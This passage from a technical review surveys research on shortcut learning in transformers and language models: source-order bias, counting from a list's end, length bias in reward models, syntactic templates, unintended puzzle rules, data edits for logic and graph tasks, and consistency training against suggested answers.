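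A model that always followed the nearer source would go from 0% to 100%, but none came close to that. Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill in 81% of the factual conflicts even when the memory was nearer, so most of its choices depended on something other than order.

When the sources disagreed about the answer's format, both Llama models shifted away from the nearer source. Pandey has no explanation for this but suggests that it may be specific to how the experiment measured format, which was by word counts and whether the output was valid structured data. When one source required an action that the other forbade, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B had strong and opposite preferences, which the order of the sources barely affected. Llama-3.1-8B shifted 18 points towards the nearer source.

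Neither source is correct in these scenarios, so the experiment measures bias rather than error rate. In a further condition, an instruction at the top gave the skill precedence, while the memory stayed nearer to the request. GPT-OSS-20B then followed the skill in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of conflict, and Llama-3.3-70B in 83% to 97%. Both models mostly obeyed the explicit rule even though position favoured the memory. Llama-3.1-8B followed the skill in only 41% of factual and 36% of procedural conflicts. Pandey did not repeat this condition with the skill nearer, so the results do not show whether position caused the remaining violations.

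The study is also limited because Pandey wrote and reviewed all the scenarios alone and tested only three open-weight models, none of them frontier models.

### Failure to find an item

A model can give a wrong answer at a favoured position without preferring that position to the rule. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models which item was at a given position in a list, or which position a given item held. The lists had 5, 10 or 20 letters or words, and positions were counted from the start or the end. Each prompt included three solved examples to make the task clear. The intended rule is itself positional, so the test measures whether a model can use position when the task requires it.

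Qwen3.5 models could usually count the items in a list, with an accuracy of 78% at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. Naming the item at a given position was much harder, especially when counting from the end. On lists of 20, the 9-billion-parameter model was right 84% of the time when counting from the start but only 16% when counting from the end. Random guessing would give 5%.

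Larger models also made such mistakes. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong letter 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last of the four letters X, V, Z, Y. Zhang and colleagues report that the other closed models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were also worse at counting from the end than from the start.

The errors can easily look like a positional shortcut. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered questions about the end of a ten-letter list, its answers clustered at a few places, whatever place the question named. The model might be biased toward those places, or its answers might fall there when the lookup fails. A control question can help separate these explanations. In Pandey's scenarios, for example, an experimenter could ask the model what each source says. If the model reports both accurately and then follows the nearer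 one, it has not failed to find the other.

Zhang and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that each item's internal representation carries its number from the start of the list. This would be enough for counting and for looking up items by position from the start. Looking up an item from the end would also require subtraction, since the third item from the end of a list of 20 is number 20 − 3 + 1 = 18.

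If models have trouble working out the position, writing out intermediate steps should help. The researchers gave the same prompts to several Qwen models, both without reasoning and with up to 256 tokens of it. Reasoning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average accuracy from 63% to 94%, almost entirely through gains on questions that required counting from the end. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models improved little or got slightly worse. Many of the larger model's original errors therefore came from answering immediately rather than from a fixed preference for certain positions. The comparison did not include the Claude or GPT models, which answered without reasoning.

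### Length in reward models and judges

A *reward model* is a network that scores answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use the scores to train language models, so a preference for length in the reward model can spread to those models. The preference comes from the reward model's training data, in which, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers appear disproportionately often among the preferred ones.

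Length is sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer, so its misuse is hard to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier attempts to remove the influence of length that also made the reward models agree less with people. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

*PIKA* (2025) examined a reward model's scores for five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer scored highest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% if length were irrelevant. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length alone could account for about a tenth of the variation in scores (0.31² ≈ 0.10). The paper reasonably concludes that length was not the dominant factor. Some of the longer answers may also have been better, so the figures don't show how much of this modest association was bias.

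Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, came closer to isolating length by using school mathematics problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. For each problem, they collected a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. A language model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, raising their average to 477 words. If a reward model's scores were based only on correctness, it should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the verbose rewrite.

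All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest, a 2023 model based on the DeBERTa architecture, was near chance when the correct solution was short, but preferred the correct solution much more often when it was long. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a preference for length, which happened to give the right answer when the correct solution was long.

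Several of the newer models were biased toward short answers and sometimes preferred a short, wrong solution to a long, correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can overcorrect. A model's length bias therefore can't be inferred from that of earlier models or from people's tendency to prefer longer answers.

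The researchers also intervened inside the reward models. Let h be the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score, and let p be the average difference in h between verbose and concise correct solutions, scaled to length one. They replaced h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. The gap between long and short solutions shrank, and accuracy on the short ones did not fall. This supports the view that the models' scores depended on verbosity and not on some unrelated difference between the problems.

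However, rewriting a solution can change more than its length. A verbose version may repeat itself or make the answer harder to find, and a reward model might penalize those flaws rather than the length. The design also had no long, incorrect solutions. Comparing those with short, correct ones would have directly tested whether the DeBERTa model's preference for length could override correctness.

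Evidence about language models that act as judges is more limited. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), one model's score on a set of hard prompts fell from 20.4 to 17.3 after a statistical correction for length, but such a correction can also remove credit for useful detail. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a reward-model test set of conflict inputs, pairs in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. The set combines the two cues, so a low score would not show whether length or formatting was responsible.

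### Sentence templates tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models use a prompt's grammatical form as a cue to its topic. They define a *syntactic template* as a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. Their main example pairs "Where is Paris located?" with the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template. A model that answers "France" to both may be responding only to the template and the name "Paris".

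To control the association, the researchers took pairs of related names from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country, and gave each type of relation its own template. They kept the wording deliberately vague. In one template, the first name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 such sentences. They then tested whether the models could complete a familiar pair in a familiar template from another domain (type of subject matter), a combination the models had not seen in training.

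The table gives accuracy for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

| Wording of the prompt | Template from the pair's own domain | Template from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

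The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 shows that sentence form mattered greatly, and the smaller models had similar drops. Replacing words with their opposites had no effect within the same domain, so the model relied little on what those words meant.

Other results show that the template was not the only factor. Random words with the right parts of speech lowered accuracy to 0.13, although a model that relied only on the template and the name would still have answered correctly. The larger model could often recognize the request in an unfamiliar form. Its accuracy was 0.84 when a paraphrase within the domain changed the template, compared with 0.53 for the smallest model.

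The design also makes it hard to say what the model should have done. Because the sentences were so vague, the template was the best clue to the intended relation. If a template had always introduced the genre of a work, there was some reason not to answer with a country when the same template appeared with the name of a city. The experiment is good evidence that models learn to associate templates with domains, but some of the lost accuracy may reflect a reasonable use of that association.

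Shaib and colleagues then tested models without further training, using existing prompts for judging the sentiment of short messages. With synonyms in the prompt, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 on "in-domain" templates to 0.48 on "cross-domain" ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy barely changed (0.84 to 0.81), while GPT-4o's fell from 0.44 to 0.21.

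These drops are weaker evidence than they look because of how the test sorts the templates. A template counts as in-domain for an item if the model answered that item correctly with it, and as cross-domain if not. Swapping in a few synonyms will often leave both the correct and incorrect answers unchanged, so any model whose answers vary with the phrasing could show a gap, whether or not it had tied templates to domains. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on these prompts. They tested no reasoning models.

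### Correct answers from unintended rules

All these tests look for shortcuts through wrong or inconsistent answers. A shortcut can also produce the right answer, and one way to look for such shortcuts is to ask the model for its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit for each colour, and had to return both the transformed grid and the rule.

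In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the digits that occurred least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid, but it would fail if the colours were represented by different digits.

The researchers sorted each stated rule by hand. Four people who independently classified a sample agreed on about 85% of the labels. The table covers only correct answers. The models used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code.

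| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the demonstrations | Rule that does not fit them | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Nearly three-quarters of o3's came with the intended rule, so shortcuts do not explain most of its success. The comparison with people is uneven because they saw coloured pictures, which offered no digits to sort, and many of their rules were too unclear to classify.

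A model may state a rule other than the one that produced its answer. o3's grids matched its stated rules in 98% of cases, which makes the rules informative, but any other rule that gives the same output on the test grid would match equally well. About 52% of o3's incorrect grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, and in those puzzles the test grid was often a conflict input. Another 9% came with the intended rule, so o3 had identified the transformation but failed to carry it out.

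Execution failures were much more common when the models received the puzzles as images. With images, o3 solved 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so accuracy alone understates how often they found the right rule.

More reasoning helped o3 solve more puzzles, but its correct answers were not consistently more likely to be based on the intended rule. The next table compares low and medium reasoning effort on the text version.

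| o3 setting | Puzzles solved | Intended rule, as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, no Python | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Medium effort, no Python | 77.1% | 68.4% |
| Low effort, with Python | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Medium effort, with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all puzzles solved with the intended rule, which rose from 49% to 53% without Python and from 46% to 55% with it. Each setting was run only once per puzzle, so the smaller differences may be noise. Beger and colleagues did not try the highest effort setting.

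In a preliminary test of GPT-5.2 at medium effort, Beger and colleagues took ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which use digits as labels for colours, and replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the usual encoding and might be using numerical shortcuts. But grids of punctuation marks are also less familiar and may be harder to read, which could lower accuracy even for a model that used the intended rule. Reassigning the same ten digits to different colours would be a sharper test, because it would disrupt rules based on numerical order while keeping the symbols familiar.

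## What makes the rule win

Finding a shortcut doesn't show how to remove it. Varying the segment lengths weakened the positional links in Kawata and colleagues' networks, and giving extra weight to the predictions that a shortcut gets wrong suppressed it in Chen and colleagues' recurrence task. Other remedies change the training examples, the form of the input or the target output. Many make the shortcut less accurate, but that helps only if the network can then learn the rule. In some experiments it could not, and accuracy fell sharply on familiar inputs while hardly improving on unfamiliar ones.

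### Breaking the correlation

The most direct remedy is to change the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed how difficult this is for logic problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is kind"), if-then rules ("If kind, calm") and a query ("Alice is calm"), and the network must decide whether the query follows. A problem's depth is the number of steps in its proof.

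The researchers trained BERT on problems from one of two generators. The first draws the facts and rules at random, then works out the answers. The second assigns the answers first and draws facts and rules that fit them. Either generator can produce every problem of the permitted size, so a network that had learned to reason should do well on both. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
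|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

BERT had enough capacity for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem up to depth 10.

One available shortcut was the number of rules. Queries in problems with more rules tend to be provable more often, because adding a rule can never make a provable query unprovable. In the rules-first data, most queries were provable once a problem had more than 40 rules. An experimenter can balance the data for one such statistic, but Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless others and that removing them all at once is computationally infeasible. The drop between generators doesn't show which statistics BERT used.

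Mixing the two generators didn't solve the problem. BERT was nearly perfect on new problems from the mixture, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55% when the researchers slightly altered the answers-first generator.

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) targeted many of these correlations at once by turning each training problem into a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make a provable query unprovable, their program removed rules or facts until the proof failed, and usually added a harmless substitute for each one. To make an unprovable query provable, it added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion.

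In the rules-first data, this cut the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of rules whose conclusion is the query from 0.49 to 0.13. Vompa and Tammet call such counts "superficial features" and use "structural features" for properties of the graph that the rules form, such as its branching. A network can use either kind without working through a proof, so either could support a structural shortcut.

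Although the overall correlations are low, the correlation with the number of rules among the edited problems alone was −0.25, nearly the reverse of the original. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network that could tell edited problems from original ones could still use the count by interpreting it in opposite ways for the two groups.

They trained eight-layer transformers on rules-first problems and combined the edits with two other changes. One let each token attend to the whole problem instead of only to earlier tokens. The other trained the network to write out proofs as well as direct answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of direct answers at depths up to 6.

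| Training | Rules-first test | Answers-first test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| With edited problems | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| With two-way attention and proofs | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| With all three changes | 98.4 | 85.7 |

When the network trained on the edited problems without proofs, its accuracy was close to chance. Across all configurations without proofs, the edits lowered accuracy on the training distribution by an average of 27.5 points. Vompa and Tammet argue that a network that can reduce its loss only through shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. Chen and colleagues' transformers had similar trouble with recurrences that offered no easy shortcut. When the network also learned from proofs, the edits helped, most of all on proofs longer than any in training.

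The edits doubled the amount of training data, and preparing them took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, roughly as long as training the network. The benefit remained when the researchers controlled for the extra training. The method also needs a program that can work out the right answer to each edited problem, which is possible for logic problems but not for most questions in ordinary language.

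### How many conflict examples are enough

A less thorough approach is to leave the correlation in place and add a few examples that break it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They built 20 sentence-classification tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a surface feature such as sentence length or whether "the" comes before "a". In one task, every positive training example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and "the" before "a". Each test sentence had one feature but not the other.

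In some runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with conflict examples labelled according to the grammatical feature. Models whose *pretraining* (the earlier training on general text) used more words generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to the grammatical feature. The standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, needed few or none.

Models with little pretraining could already use the grammatical features when no surface feature fitted the labels, but they still preferred surface features when both kinds fitted. This may be why so few conflict examples could work, since they only had to shift the model's preference to a feature it could already use. A network that hasn't yet learned the rule may need far more. For Chou and Hoang's one-layer transformers, conflict examples were not enough even when they made up a tenth of the training data.

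A percentage can also mislead if it counts examples to which the shortcut doesn't apply. In MNLI, the examples that contradicted the word-overlap heuristic were 11% of the pairs with complete overlap but only 0.07% of the data set. In Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, the surface feature predicted a label for every example, so the two percentages were the same. The HANS-like examples that later stopped BERT from relying on the overlap heuristic made up about 7% of its enlarged training set.

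### Matching the data to the network's capacity

Training on hard examples can strengthen a shortcut if the network is too small to solve them by the rule. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links. For every pair of nodes, the network had to predict whether a path connects them. The intended rule is to follow the links. A shortcut is to call two nodes connected if both have many links, which often works on random graphs because well-linked nodes tend to be in the same large group.

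Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes got almost every new random graph completely right, but almost none of the graphs that consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes.

To find out whether the networks were too small, Ye and colleagues calculated how far a simplified transformer can follow links. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked, and also wherever a node meets itself. An entry of Aᵏ is then positive exactly when a path of at most k links joins the two nodes. The first layer receives A and the identity matrix I. With the simplest choice of weights, and leaving out a constant factor, its output includes

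(I + A²)A = A + A³,

so it can detect paths of up to three links. The second layer combines three copies of that result and reaches A⁹, or nine links. In general, L layers reach 3ᴸ links.

The *diameter* of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Ye and colleagues prove that an L-layer network of this type can be right on every graph with a diameter up to 3ᴸ. They also prove that, if its weights aren't negative, it must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1. Trained networks matched this limit closely. Those with two layers were at least 99% accurate on connected nodes up to nine links apart and unreliable beyond that.

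The ten-node chains have a diameter of nine, so a two-layer network could have handled them. It failed because of its training data. When two connected nodes are more than nine links apart, two layers can't connect them by following links, but the heuristic may still give the right answer, so such examples strengthen it. Graphs with separate parts weaken the heuristic, because it wrongly connects well-linked nodes in different parts. Ye and colleagues prove that the balance between these effects determines whether the heuristic grows or disappears in their simplified network.

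The proposed remedy is to remove training graphs that exceed the network's capacity. Ordinary two-layer transformers trained only on graphs with a diameter of nine or less generalized to the two chains. A small share of harder graphs did no harm in the simplified network. Removing too many graphs, however, hurt performance. One-layer networks, which can reach three links, did best when the training graphs had diameters of up to three. With a limit of two, they solved only the shorter test chains.

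To use this remedy, a developer has to know the network's capacity and measure the difficulty of every example. Diameter measures difficulty for graphs, but an essay or a conversation has no obvious equivalent. The remedy also doesn't increase the network's capacity, so a two-layer network that has learned the algorithm still fails beyond nine links.

### Learning a rule from indirect evidence

Training data can determine a rule without showing every case of it. In Gray (2026), *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, small transformers predicted how a row of 0s and 1s changes over time. In one version, each new value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray excluded one from the training loss wherever it occurred.

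Copying the answer from the most similar group would fail if the hidden group is 110, because the right answer is 0 but the groups that differ from it in one place (010, 100 and 111) all give 1. The network can still learn the right answer because it has to predict four steps ahead. If it outputs 1 for 110, the row is wrong at the next step, and that error causes mistakes in later predictions that do count towards the loss.

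With long training, this worked in 47 of 60 runs, which reached at least 70% accuracy on the hidden group. Another rule has 32 possible groups, and when Gray hid eight of them, all ten runs succeeded. None did when the network predicted only one step ahead. With predictions further ahead, all ten runs still succeeded with 14 groups hidden but none did with 16, so indirect evidence can stop being enough quite suddenly.

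Gray's second experiment used operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network received numbers that satisfied

(a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c = d,

where ∘₁ and ∘₂ are two unnamed operations out of seven. It had to identify both, then apply them with a new number in place of c. Gray trained it on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and tested it on the remaining one. The operations act on binary digits. For example, AND gives a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1, and a right shift drops the last digit. The table gives accuracy on four held-out pairs, in percent, when the network wrote out the intermediate results and when it only named the operations.

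| Held-out pair | Intermediate results | Names only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2 | 29.1 |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3 | 14.5 |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4 | 33.3 |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2 | 6.1 |

The networks scored between 88% and 94% on the pairs they had trained on, whichever pair Gray held out, so those scores didn't predict the differences in the table. Gray attributes the low score for the last pair to the information that a right shift discards. The shift turns both 12 (1100) and 13 (1101) into 6 (110), so a network that confuses 12 with 13 before the shift still gets the right result. A network can therefore fit the training examples with an approximate version of the operation, which fails when the held-out pair requires the exact one.

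This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. AND and a left shift, which drops the first of six digits, also discard information, yet the network did twice as well on that pair. The network also failed to use evidence in the training data. A simple program that built a table of each operation from the training examples and then tried all the pairs scored 99.8% on the right shift followed by XOR. Across all 49 pairs, the network's accuracy ranged from 9% to 73%, and the hardest pairs involved operations that are easily confused, such as AND and OR.

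### Positions, index hints and scratchpads

Writing out intermediate results changes the network's output. Developers can also change how the network reads its input, to make the rule easier to carry out or the positional shortcut harder. For example, suppose a network learns column addition with three-digit numbers and writes the answer starting with the last digit. For 457 + 268, it writes 5, 2, 7.

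A network that writes the sum of 457 and 268 starting from the units digit needs the 7 and the 8 to produce the first digit, 5. In the string `457+268=`, the 7 is five places before the equals sign. A network trained only on three-digit numbers can learn to read the character five places back, but in `3457+1268=` that character is the plus sign.

*Index hints* label the digits by column:

`a4b5c7+a2b6c8=c5b2a7`

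The network can now find the digits it needs in numbers of any length by looking for the two earlier copies of the same label, much as an induction head does. The labels roughly double the length of the sequence, and someone has to insert them correctly. In training, they should start at a random letter so that the network learns to use later letters as well as a to c.

*Randomized positions* keep the text and the order of the tokens but give each training example a new set of increasing position numbers. The eight tokens of `457+268=` might be numbered 3, 11, 12, 30, 41, 58, 77 and 90 instead of 1 to 8. The network then gets little practice at linking any two particular numbers, and it trains on the higher numbers that longer inputs will need. However, neighbouring tokens may now have distant numbers, which makes it harder to look back exactly one place, as an induction head must. The method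 also leaves some positional rules correct on the training data. In the trigger-copying task, the middle token would still be the right answer on every training sequence with equal fillers.

A *scratchpad* is space for intermediate steps, which the network learns to write before its answer:

- Column c: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1.
- Column b: 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, write 2, carry 1.
- Column a: 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

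When a network adds numbers using a scratchpad, each step needs only two digits and a carry, so the network doesn't have to work out a long chain of carries at once. But it still has to find the right digits, and a scratchpad alone doesn't prevent it from looking for them at a fixed distance, as Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers may have done.

On Vompa and Tammet's answers-first logic problems, training on proofs raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 19 points, even though the network gave them without writing a proof. Writing the proof first raised accuracy further. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the two ways of answering for networks trained with all three changes.

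| Answers-first problems | Direct answer | Written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Depth up to 6, as in training | 85.7 | 97.4 |
| Depth 7 to 12 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| Depth 7 to 12, up to twice as many statements | 55.4 | 60.8 |

Writing out steps helped the networks do well on a wider range of problems, but accuracy still fell towards chance on problems both deeper and larger than those in training. Within the training range, adding layers instead, up to 128, closed the gap between direct answers and written proofs, but training the largest network took about two weeks rather than 12 hours.

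Vompa and Tammet found a similar gap in existing language models with about 30 billion parameters. Without written steps, the models guessed at random on answers-first problems from depth 2 onwards. With written steps, Qwen 3 was right more than 90% of the time.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can rarely rebuild a large language model's training data, but they can train the finished model further. *Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One version matches the model's written answers across prompts with and without the cue, and the others match its internal activations, its attention patterns or how often it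 gives the suggested answer.

All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they also made them follow right ones less often, by about the same amount. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered wrongly without a suggestion, then added one that was either right or wrong. Before the extra training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the two declines differed by at most seven percentage points.

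The training objective explains much of this. A model can satisfy it perfectly by ignoring the cue, and 80% of the cues in training were wrong. When Gupta and colleagues used the correct answers to decide what one of the methods should teach, the model kept more of its response to right suggestions but resisted wrong ones less. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because a model that can't find the correct answer on its own has little basis for telling a right suggestion from a wrong one when the suggestion comes without evidence.

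The effect of the training also depended on the cue's position. Every training cue came before the question, and the effect was usually much weaker when the cue came after the answer options. For cues at the end of the prompt, the versions that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. The rules "ignore unsupported suggestions" and "ignore suggestions at the start" fitted the training prompts equally well. Placing the training cues at four different positions made one method work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it halved the effect for cues at the start.

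The mechanism behind the original behaviour also remained. Gupta and colleagues took a few attention heads that carry the cue's influence and reset them to their values without a cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

A training objective that rewards correct answers instead of consistent ones might preserve useful cues. Gupta and colleagues cite *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time. They say the resulting models still did well when the cue was right.
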